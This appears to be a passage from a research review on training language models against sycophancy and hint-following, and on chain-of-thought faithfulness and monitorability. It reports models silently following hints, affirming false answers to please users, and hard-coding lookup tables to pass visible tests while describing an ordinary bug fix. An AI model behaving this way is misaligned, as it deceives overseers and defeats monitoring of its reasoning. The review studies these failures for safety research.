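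The other uses the answer key to choose the target. It keeps the model's own answer when that answer is right, and uses the cued answer when the model is wrong and the cue is correct. It drops questions where both are wrong.

Neither version made BCT selective. On Gemma, the ratio was 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 for Bayes-BCT with $r=0.8$ and 1.06 for the version with the answer key. Both versions reduced harmful-cue following less than ordinary BCT did, so they mostly weakened BCT's overall effect. On Llama, neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

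Bayes-BCT failed because its targets were computed as if the cues were right 80% of the time, when only about 20% of them were. The targets therefore often taught the model to follow wrong cues. With four options and $r=0.8$, the cue multiplies the odds on the option it names by 12. If Gemma gives 60% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong answer named by the cue, the target is the cued answer 75% of the time.

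The failure of the answer-key version is more informative about the difficulty, because its targets fit the simple policy of keeping correct answers and accepting the cue otherwise. But only about a fifth of its question targets required Gemma to switch to the cued answer, and the method trained Gemma by imitation, which also failed to teach Yang and Yeung's threshold rule. The training method may therefore have mattered as much as the targets.

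Placing the training cues at all four positions made BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt too, but did not make it more selective between wrong and correct cues. On Llama, it also halved BCT's effect on cues at the front.

### What a bare suggestion is worth

A model that is no longer swayed by correct suggestions isn't clearly at fault here, because the suggestions came with no reasons and no track record. In the training data, such suggestions were right about 20% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice among four options. By the formula from the first section, $3r/(1-r)$, such a suggestion should multiply the odds on its option by about 0.74. A model that learned from the data how much to trust these suggestions would ignore them or count them slightly against the suggested option.

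The experiment therefore shows that consistency training does not preserve the benefit of correct cues, but it does not show that the models rejected cues they had good reason to trust. It also tested only two small models, with one kind of training cue and no chain of thought. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before they answer, and a model that writes out its reasoning might compare the suggestion with its own work. Wang and colleagues' EIT preserved accuracy with most correct cues, so resistance training does not always cause this loss.

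*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. A model therefore loses little by learning to ignore "Are you sure?", though it would lose more by ignoring people who offer evidence.

### When the user brings evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tests this in two-turn conversations. After the model answers correctly, the user names a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" After the model answers incorrectly, it receives a reference note supporting the right answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's opinion. The table gives the share of answers that the model changed when it had not yet had any special training, averaged over four sets of questions.

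| Model | Gives up a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer, neutral note | Corrects a wrong answer, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong answers from evidence, or to do both. On a set of fact-checking questions, training the larger Llama to resist pressure made it give up right answers 32.9 points less often. But the training reduced how often it corrected wrong answers by even more, 53.7 points when it saw the neutral note and 48.9 points when the note came as the user's claim.

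That Llama did not show this loss on questions about lesser-known people and things, where the same training made it give up right answers 41.9 points less often and correct wrong ones about 10 points more often. Across the two Llamas and Gemma, training against pressure made the models resist it better in all 12 combinations of model and question set, but the paper counts a trade-off in nine of them. That count includes a case where one of the two measures of updating fell by only 1.2 points. The training made Qwen, which already resisted pressure well, yield more often on every question set.

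Training on both goals at once helped, but 7 of the 16 combinations still did not improve on both. One reason may be that yielding and updating use many of the same parts of the model. On one question set, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Pressure and evidence also changed activations in similar directions on average. When the researchers steered activations along these directions, 5 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding. Removing the part the two directions share raised that to 10, so the behaviours can be separated to some extent.

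The evidence in this study always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepts every reference note would get full marks for updating. This is the reverse of the flaw in the usual robustness test. The study shows that training against pressure can make a model worse at using good evidence, but not whether a model that uses good evidence would also reject a false note.

### Models that reason before answering

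In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. They collected cases in which a model knew the right answer but affirmed a false one under pressure. In most cases, the prompt told the model to please a user with a mistaken belief. They then trained each model to respond under pressure as it would to a neutral prompt, which is essentially BCT. On new questions, false affirmations fell from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% for the DeepSeek model.

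Agreement with users who suggested the correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 76.3% for QwQ and from 88.9% to 50.0% for the DeepSeek model. Both models also became worse at following instructions unrelated to the user's opinion. Before training, they kept 27 and 28 of 30 secrets that a prompt asked them to keep, such as a planned surprise, but afterwards each kept two. QwQ's compliance with harmless system instructions fell from 94.2% to 74.8%. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness, meaning that a model trained on responses written without the context learns to ignore it.

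Their remedy, PACT, changes the training target so that the chain of thought acknowledges the pressure before declining to follow it. It also adds examples that pair ordinary system prompts with the model's original responses. False affirmations stayed at 2.5% or lower, while secret-keeping and compliance with instructions returned to nearly their original levels. But agreement with correct users barely recovered, reaching 77.0% for QwQ and 52.8% for the DeepSeek model.

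PACT separates two reasons why a model might stop using correct cues. The model may no longer consider the context, a problem PACT largely fixed, or it may consider the user's suggestion and still not follow it. Tang and Khanna split the results by whether the model could answer without the suggestion.

| Suggestion | QwQ, before → after PACT | DeepSeek distilled, before → after PACT |
|---|---|---|
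| Correct, model can answer alone | 95% → 91% | 96% → 77% |
| Correct, model can't answer alone | 82% → 30% | 81% → 25% |
| Wrong, model can't answer alone | 58% → 4% | 45% → 2% |

Most of the loss came from questions the models couldn't answer alone, where a correct suggestion is most useful. Tang and Khanna say the models can't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones on these questions, and they regard the change as a choice not to defer when the model has no belief of its own.

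The models could apparently distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones a little. QwQ accepted correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, by 24 points before PACT and 26 points after. For the DeepSeek model, the gap fell from 36 points to 23. QwQ's acceptance of correct suggestions therefore fell by about as many points as its acceptance of wrong ones, and the DeepSeek model's fell by more, much as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Proportionally, though, PACT made both models more selective, since it removed over 90% of their agreement with wrong suggestions and about two-thirds of their agreement with correct ones. Some of the remaining agreement may have come from questions that the models occasionally get right unaided.

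Another training target kept more of the benefit of correct suggestions. Tang and Khanna added an honesty instruction to the pressured prompt and trained the models on their own correct responses to it. QwQ then agreed with correct users 90.4% of the time and the DeepSeek model 86.1%. But under this target the models also resisted wrong suggestions less, with false affirmations remaining at 4.4% for QwQ and 17.6% for the DeepSeek model.

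### Measuring selectivity

Some evaluations now test whether assistants accept correct suggestions as well as resist wrong ones. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) does this with 600 multiple-choice items from eight domains, built on 272 distinct questions. It applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, authority and an explicit wrong suggestion), each in three wordings. Sinha tested seven widely used assistants and found that they varied substantially in both robustness and selectivity. Assistants that were willing to change their answers were not necessarily selective.

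Some measures count every change of answer as a fault, even when the change is a valid correction. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 responses that an earlier benchmark's method had flagged as sycophantic, and judged 9 of them to be valid corrections. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) divides the rate at which helpful nudges correct wrong answers by the rate at which misleading nudges overturn right ones, and takes a value above 1 as a sign of selective updating. But a model that follows any nudge when it is unsure could also score above 1, because it is usually less sure of its wrong answers. The ratio also doesn't show how often a model uses helpful nudges. A model that follows nudges on 2% of the questions it gets wrong and 1% of those it gets right would score 2, even though it ignores almost every nudge.

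A test could settle the question by giving each model the same questions with no cue, a correct cue and each possible wrong cue. The cues would differ only in the option they name. Some questions would be ones the model can answer and others ones it can't, and its confidence would be estimated beforehand from repeated samples without a cue. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) offers a way to control how forceful the cues are, by keeping most of the sentence constant and using people's ratings of how much pressure each version exerts.

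The test would also vary what the model knows about the source. In one condition the prompt would say nothing about reliability. In the others it would state that the source is right 25%, 50% or 90% of the time. Researchers could run the correct and wrong versions of every question and then weight the results to match the stated reliability. If accuracy is $a_c$ with a correct cue and $a_w$ on average with a wrong one, the expected accuracy with a source that is right with probability $r$ is

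$$A(r) = r\,a_c + (1-r)\,a_w.$$

The larger Llama in *Too Big to Fool* shows why this weighting matters. It scored 82% without a hint, 58% with a wrong one and 99% with a correct one. If its hints were right 25% of the time, its expected accuracy would be 68%, so training it to ignore them would raise accuracy by 14 points. If they were right 90% of the time, its expected accuracy would be 95%, and the same training would lower it by 13 points. The training would make no difference at a reliability of about 59%. A test with only wrong cues corresponds to $r=0$, where ignoring the source always looks best.

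Each cue should also appear at several positions, including some not used in training, since otherwise a method might look selective only at positions where it has no effect. Some prompts should include a document as well as a user's opinion. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses a benchmark with both, where the model's original answer, the user's answer and the document's answer can all differ, so the final answer shows which one the model followed. The document would need to be wrong in some cases, to identify models that trust any reference note.

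Researchers could then compare copies of one model, each trained with one method (consistency training, EIT, PBT or Yang and Yeung's reliability training), with and without a chain of thought. If training reduces how often a model follows cues by the same amount at every stated reliability, it hasn't taught the model to tell reliable cues from unreliable ones. A selective model would stop following a source that is right 25% of the time but, when its own confidence is low, would still follow one that is right 90% of the time.

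When the prompt contains no information about reliability, the test can measure only how much a model trusts people by default. Whether that is too much or too little trust depends on how often users are right when they disagree with the model. A benchmark with equal numbers of correct and wrong cues cannot measure that.

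## Does handling cues well make the chain of thought faithful?

The selectivity test just described scores only answers, so a model could pass it without explaining why it accepted one suggestion and rejected another. Following a cue is separate from reporting it in the chain of thought. Suppose the right answer is C and the prompt includes a professor's opinion that it is B.

| | Reports the cue | Omits the cue |
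|---|---|---|
| **Resists the cue, answers C** | "The professor says B, but the calculation gives C." | Gives the calculation for C and nothing else |
| **Follows the cue, answers B** | "I get C, but I'll defer to the professor." | Argues for B as if nobody had suggested it |

When a model follows a cue without mentioning it, its chain of thought leaves out what produced the answer. It is harder to judge a model that resists a cue and doesn't mention it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their right answers despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many still failed to mention the cue. The paper treats these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness, but a model that solved the problem without using the cue has no influence to report. The omission matters only if the cue changed the reasoning, for instance by prompting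 a second check, and we can't tell whether it did from the answer alone.

### What a disclosure rate leaves out

The hint test covers only the bottom row of the table. Its disclosure rate is calculated only from answers that follow the cue, so training that changes how often a model follows cues also changes which answers are counted.

Suppose researchers add a wrong cue to 200 prompts. Before training, 40 answers follow the cue and 20 of those (50%) disclose it. After training, 4 answers follow the cue and 1 of those (25%) discloses it. By the hint test, the model has become half as faithful, even though the number of answers that the cue changed without disclosure has fallen from 20 to 3.

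The lower rate doesn't show that the model now hides something it used to disclose. The model may have been silent in all three of the silent cases before training too, and only a comparison of the same questions before and after training could show whether it was. Four cases are also too few to estimate a rate, since one in four gives a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 70%.

The disclosure rate still matters for cues that the training didn't cover. If a new kind of cue sways 100 of the 200 answers, a model that discloses the cue's influence 50% of the time hides it in 50 answers, while one that discloses it 25% of the time hides it in 75. Training could therefore make a model safer against familiar cues but riskier against unfamiliar ones. This is a particular concern with BCT, whose training targets never mention the cue. The concern is greater if later training undoes the resistance,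 as the faulty reward did in Turpin and colleagues' experiment.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* reports both properties for its 15 models and combines them into a rate of silent adoption, using the same multiplication as the earlier estimates of silent copying. In the example above, this rate falls from $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$ to $0.02 \times 0.75 = 1.5\%$.

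The cues in that study are a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, and a model discloses a preference when its chain of thought states a decision to tailor the answer to it. The OLMo models rarely disclosed preferences that came from a tool's output, but they also seldom followed these preferences, so their silent adoption was low. The gpt-oss models did worse, because they often followed preferences and rarely disclosed them.

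Where the preference appeared also affected the two properties differently. Across all models, answers followed the preference 58% of the time when the user's message stated it and 43% of the time when the model had to infer it from a tool's output, such as a set of emails. But all 15 models had higher rates of silent adoption for tool outputs than for user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

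The researchers also told the models to name the source of all relevant information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool outputs and user messages in seven models. But in four of them, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted preferences in the user's message more often, which is not an improvement.

### Making the use of a hint visible

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* measures both properties during training. In its first experiment, described earlier, a professor's guess about an arithmetic problem is right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model settled near 75%, what it would get by always copying the guess. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses more often, while the rate at which its chain of thought mentioned the guess stayed low and erratic.

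The researchers wanted information from the prompt to reach the answer through the chain of thought and not directly. They kept the sampled responses and the rewards unchanged and tried four ways of altering the update:

- **Update mask:** while computing the update, the program prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can still attend to the prompt, but the update doesn't strengthen that attention directly.
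- **CoT Gradient:** only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the weights. The model computes everything as usual, and the learning signal from the answer can still reach those positions.
- **FACT:** the program distorts the model's representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the training loss, then computes the update with the distortion in place. This should discourage reliance on details of the prompt.

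They also tested the methods on a programming task, in which Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. Under every method, the models learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

| Training | Hint appears in chain of thought | Accuracy when the hint is wrong | Lookup table appears in chain of thought |
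|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Rarely | Baseline | Almost never |
| Update mask | Much more often | No clear gain | Much more often |
| Gradient mask | Much more often | No clear gain | Almost never |
| CoT Gradient | Much more often | Clearly higher | Much more often, and most consistently |
| FACT | Much more often | No clear gain | Much more often |

All four methods made the use of hints more visible in arithmetic, but only CoT Gradient clearly helped the model resist wrong ones. In a further experiment, even CoT Gradient improved only visibility. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Models trained with ordinary GRPO and with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often, and were equally accurate when there were no hints. Among responses that followed a hint, the share that disclosed it fell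 during GRPO training. With CoT Gradient, the share that mentioned it implicitly levelled off at about 90%, and the share that mentioned it explicitly held steady.

The arithmetic measure of visibility is lenient because it counts any chain of thought that contains the hinted number. Three-quarters of the hints were right, so a model that worked out the answer itself would often write that number too. To test whether the written number mattered, the researchers changed it in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared how much the answer probabilities shifted. After ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain of thought had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more.

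This shows that the answer came to depend on the written number, but not that the reader can tell where the number came from. A model that copies 42 from the professor, writes "the result is 42" and then takes its answer from that line would pass the test. Similarly, the chains of thought in the paper's programming examples contain the lookup table, but the sentences around it still describe an ordinary bug fix. A monitor could catch the cheating by checking the code, but could miss it if it relied on the description.

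The paper also proposes a measure that needs no planted hint. Let $g_t$ be how strongly a small change to the representation of token $t$ would change the loss on the answer. The prompt's share of the total influence is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} g_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt, reasoning, answer}} g_t}.$$

In arithmetic, this share was lower after all four methods than after ordinary training. But the evidence that the measure tracks faithfulness is thin. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint 89.4% of the time and a distilled DeepSeek model 54.3%, and the measure correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful. With only two models, however, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time.

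### Models disclose correct hints less often

A 2026 replication of Anthropic's hint test covered 30 models, including ten Claude models, and used correct hints as well as wrong ones. Anthropic had said such tests no longer worked on its recent models because those models had largely stopped using the hints. The replication found that they still used hints, though much less often when the hint was wrong.

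All 30 models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. One plausible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to explain why it follows the hint anyway. A correct hint may lead the model to a valid derivation that no longer seems to need the hint.

Part of the gap came from how the test counts disclosure. To count, a chain of thought had to both mention the hint and rely on it, and reliance is hard to judge when the reasoning is sound. When the replication counted any mention, the median gap shrank to about 21 points. Another part came from chance. A correct hint counted as changing the answer only if the model had first answered wrongly, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. Removing every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without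 the hint cut the median gap to 19 points.

The gap remained in all 30 models after each check, but its size is uncertain. Most of the Claude models had only 14 to 63 usable MMLU questions with a correct hint, because they got few questions wrong. The GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

If the pattern holds, selective training could lower a model's overall disclosure rate without making it less likely to disclose either kind of hint. Suppose a model follows 40 wrong hints and discloses 70% of them, and follows 60 correct hints and discloses 40%. It discloses 52 of the 100 hints it follows. If training reduces the wrong hints it follows to 10 and changes nothing else, it discloses 31 of 70, or 44%. The number of hints it follows without disclosing them falls from 48 to 39, and 36 of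 those 39 are correct. Following those 36 doesn't reduce accuracy, but an auditor still wouldn't know that the model had relied on a hint.

### Do conflicting cues make models reason?

Conflicting cues might force a model to weigh them in writing. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) present evidence for this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They removed one sentence of the chain of thought at a time on four artificial tasks with 100 examples each. The table gives the percentage of removals that changed the answer.

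| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with one telling word | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Review with conflicting words | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Classification by three features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Chained arithmetic | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the three models that otherwise depend little on their reasoning steps consistently depend on them most when cues conflict. Their figures support this for DeepSeek and Claude but not for GPT-OSS, which depended more on its steps in the arithmetic and classification tasks. Claude's increase from 3% to 35% is too large to dismiss as noise, but four models and 100 artificial examples per task are a narrow basis for a general claim.

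The experiment also provides little evidence about hints. Its cues are opposing judgments within a film review, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, so they are part of the problem itself. Such a review may have no clear overall verdict, so removing a sentence could change the answer because the model was undecided, even if it had not reasoned more carefully.

Basu and Chakraborty also suggest that models which depend more on their reasoning are easier to mislead. They showed each of 11 models its own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether it agreed. Models that depended more on their steps tended to agree more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Phi-4-reasoning is also a counterexample, since it depended more on its steps than DeepSeek-R1 did but agreed with wrong answers only 8.2% of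 the time, compared with 21.6% for R1. Yu and colleagues' CRoS experiment is more direct evidence of a link, because training one model to depend more on its reasoning also made it follow hints more often.

### Influence that passes through the written steps

So far, an answer that follows a hint without disclosing it has counted as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this, arguing that a hint can change the written reasoning, which can then change the answer, even if the text never mentions the hint. In that case the chain of thought is incomplete, but the model did use that reasoning to reach its answer.

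The paper tests this by combining prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and chain of thought $c$. The subscript $h$ marks a prompt that contains the hint, or a chain of thought written in response to one. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

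Suppose the hinted answer has probability 0.10 when the prompt contains no hint and the reasoning was written without one. If adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If keeping the original prompt but swapping in reasoning written under the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25.

The professor's hint had an indirect effect above zero in all three small models and on all three question sets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When the hint was an answer in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits reasoning that merely justifies a copied answer. When black squares marked the answer, the indirect effect was generally larger. The results were less uniform in bigger models, and the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative for Qwen-3-32B.

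An indirect effect shows that the text influenced the answer, but an invented derivation can also influence it. If a model copies B from a hint without saying so and writes a convincing argument for B, another run given that argument will probably choose B too. The reasoning may also state the answer, and Garcia found that small models largely follow the last answer they read. The result counts against the view that unmentioned hints always bypass the chain of thought, but it doesn't show that the chain of thought is faithful.

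The paper also argues that models often fail to mention hints only because they have limited room to explain themselves. The researchers sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that follow the hint also discloses it. With the professor's hint and 16 responses, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the two small Llama models. With the other two hints, it rose little as $k$ increased. The researchers take this difference between hints as a sign that many omissions of the professor's hint are incomplete explanations.

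Differences in the ordinary disclosure rate could produce the same pattern. A model that discloses a hint in 13% of independent responses has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, while a model that discloses it in 0.5% has an 8% chance. A user usually sees one response, so a disclosure in another sample doesn't help them. The judge that detected disclosure was unreliable, since only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated their tests of whether the answer depended on the reasoning, using only responses that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

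This objection doesn't undermine the evidence that training can reduce cue-following, because that evidence comes from the answers alone. The evidence that BCT reduces disclosure also holds, as a finding about what the model reports. But a fall in disclosure doesn't show that the answer depends less on the written reasoning than it did before. Testing that requires intervening on the reasoning, as in the interventions used for the dependence rewards.

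### Many small nudges

Which kind of training could remove an unmentioned hint's influence depends on how the hint changes the reasoning. The hint might cause one obvious leap, or it might bias many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which the hint takes effect.

They had a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model answer MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's wrong hint and 100 times without it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then cut its chain of thought after each sentence, added the part before the cut to the question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

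Macar and colleagues found that the more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model without the hint gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and the model didn't immediately notice an error and backtrack. They call this nudged reasoning.

Small nudges from a hint can add up to a large change in a model's answer. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 10%, and a hint biases ten successive choices, each of which multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.2. The odds rise by a factor of about 6, and the probability reaches 41%, although no single step looks suspicious.

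The gradual increase alone doesn't prove that the hint caused each step. The researchers chose responses that ended in the hinted answer, and a response that reached the same answer without a hint might show a similar increase when transplanted. The models' use of the word "Wait" is better evidence of a change in how they reason. They often write it when they begin to reconsider, and across all the responses it appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

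Macar and colleagues also studied a case without a planted answer. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The researchers changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. This changed which considerations the model raised, such as whether the candidate was overqualified, and those changes helped explain differences in its decisions. Each remark could be a fair comment on the résumé, so someone reading a single chain of thought would have little reason to suspect bias.

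Nudged reasoning is a problem for rewards that score the text. A process reward may be high because each step is plausible, and a dependence reward may be high because the answer does follow from the text. Nudged reasoning does less to weaken the case for consistency training. BCT's targets include the reasoning, so it penalises a biased choice of facts as well as a biased answer, whereas RMCT puts direct pressure only on the answer.

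Disclosure training is still possible if the cue's influence is spread over many steps, but the model can't report a single moment when it used the cue. CST's simulator test is more suitable because it doesn't require the model to name one. A single answer with the cue may differ by chance from a single answer without it, so many samples of each would give a better estimate of what the model should disclose.

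### A record or a scratchpad

METR argues that most safety analyses don't require a completely faithful chain of thought, one that gives a full account of the model's thinking. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and says developers should ask whether the text contains enough information to catch the behaviour they worry about. The main evidence is METR's experiment with complex clues, described earlier.

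The argument is weaker for preferences, which are easier to follow without writing anything down. In these cases, the chain of thought can be of little help to a monitor. In the study of 15 models, GPT-5.6-Luna read responses from eight of them and rated how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. It rated a response that followed the preference above one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by only 1 to 2 points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable improvement when the preference came from a tool. The monitor also tended to do worse where silent adoption was more common.

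METR's objection limits what the training experiments can show about danger, because the tests of BCT, VFT and CST relied almost entirely on simple cues. We can't infer from them that a model trained with BCT would hide a complicated plan, or that VFT would be needed to expose one. If the argument from difficulty is right, even a model that has learned not to mention cues would have to write out the steps for decoding a complex one. Researchers could test this by giving METR's clues to copies of one model from before and after consistency training, and checking whether the decoding steps remain when mentions of the clue disappear.
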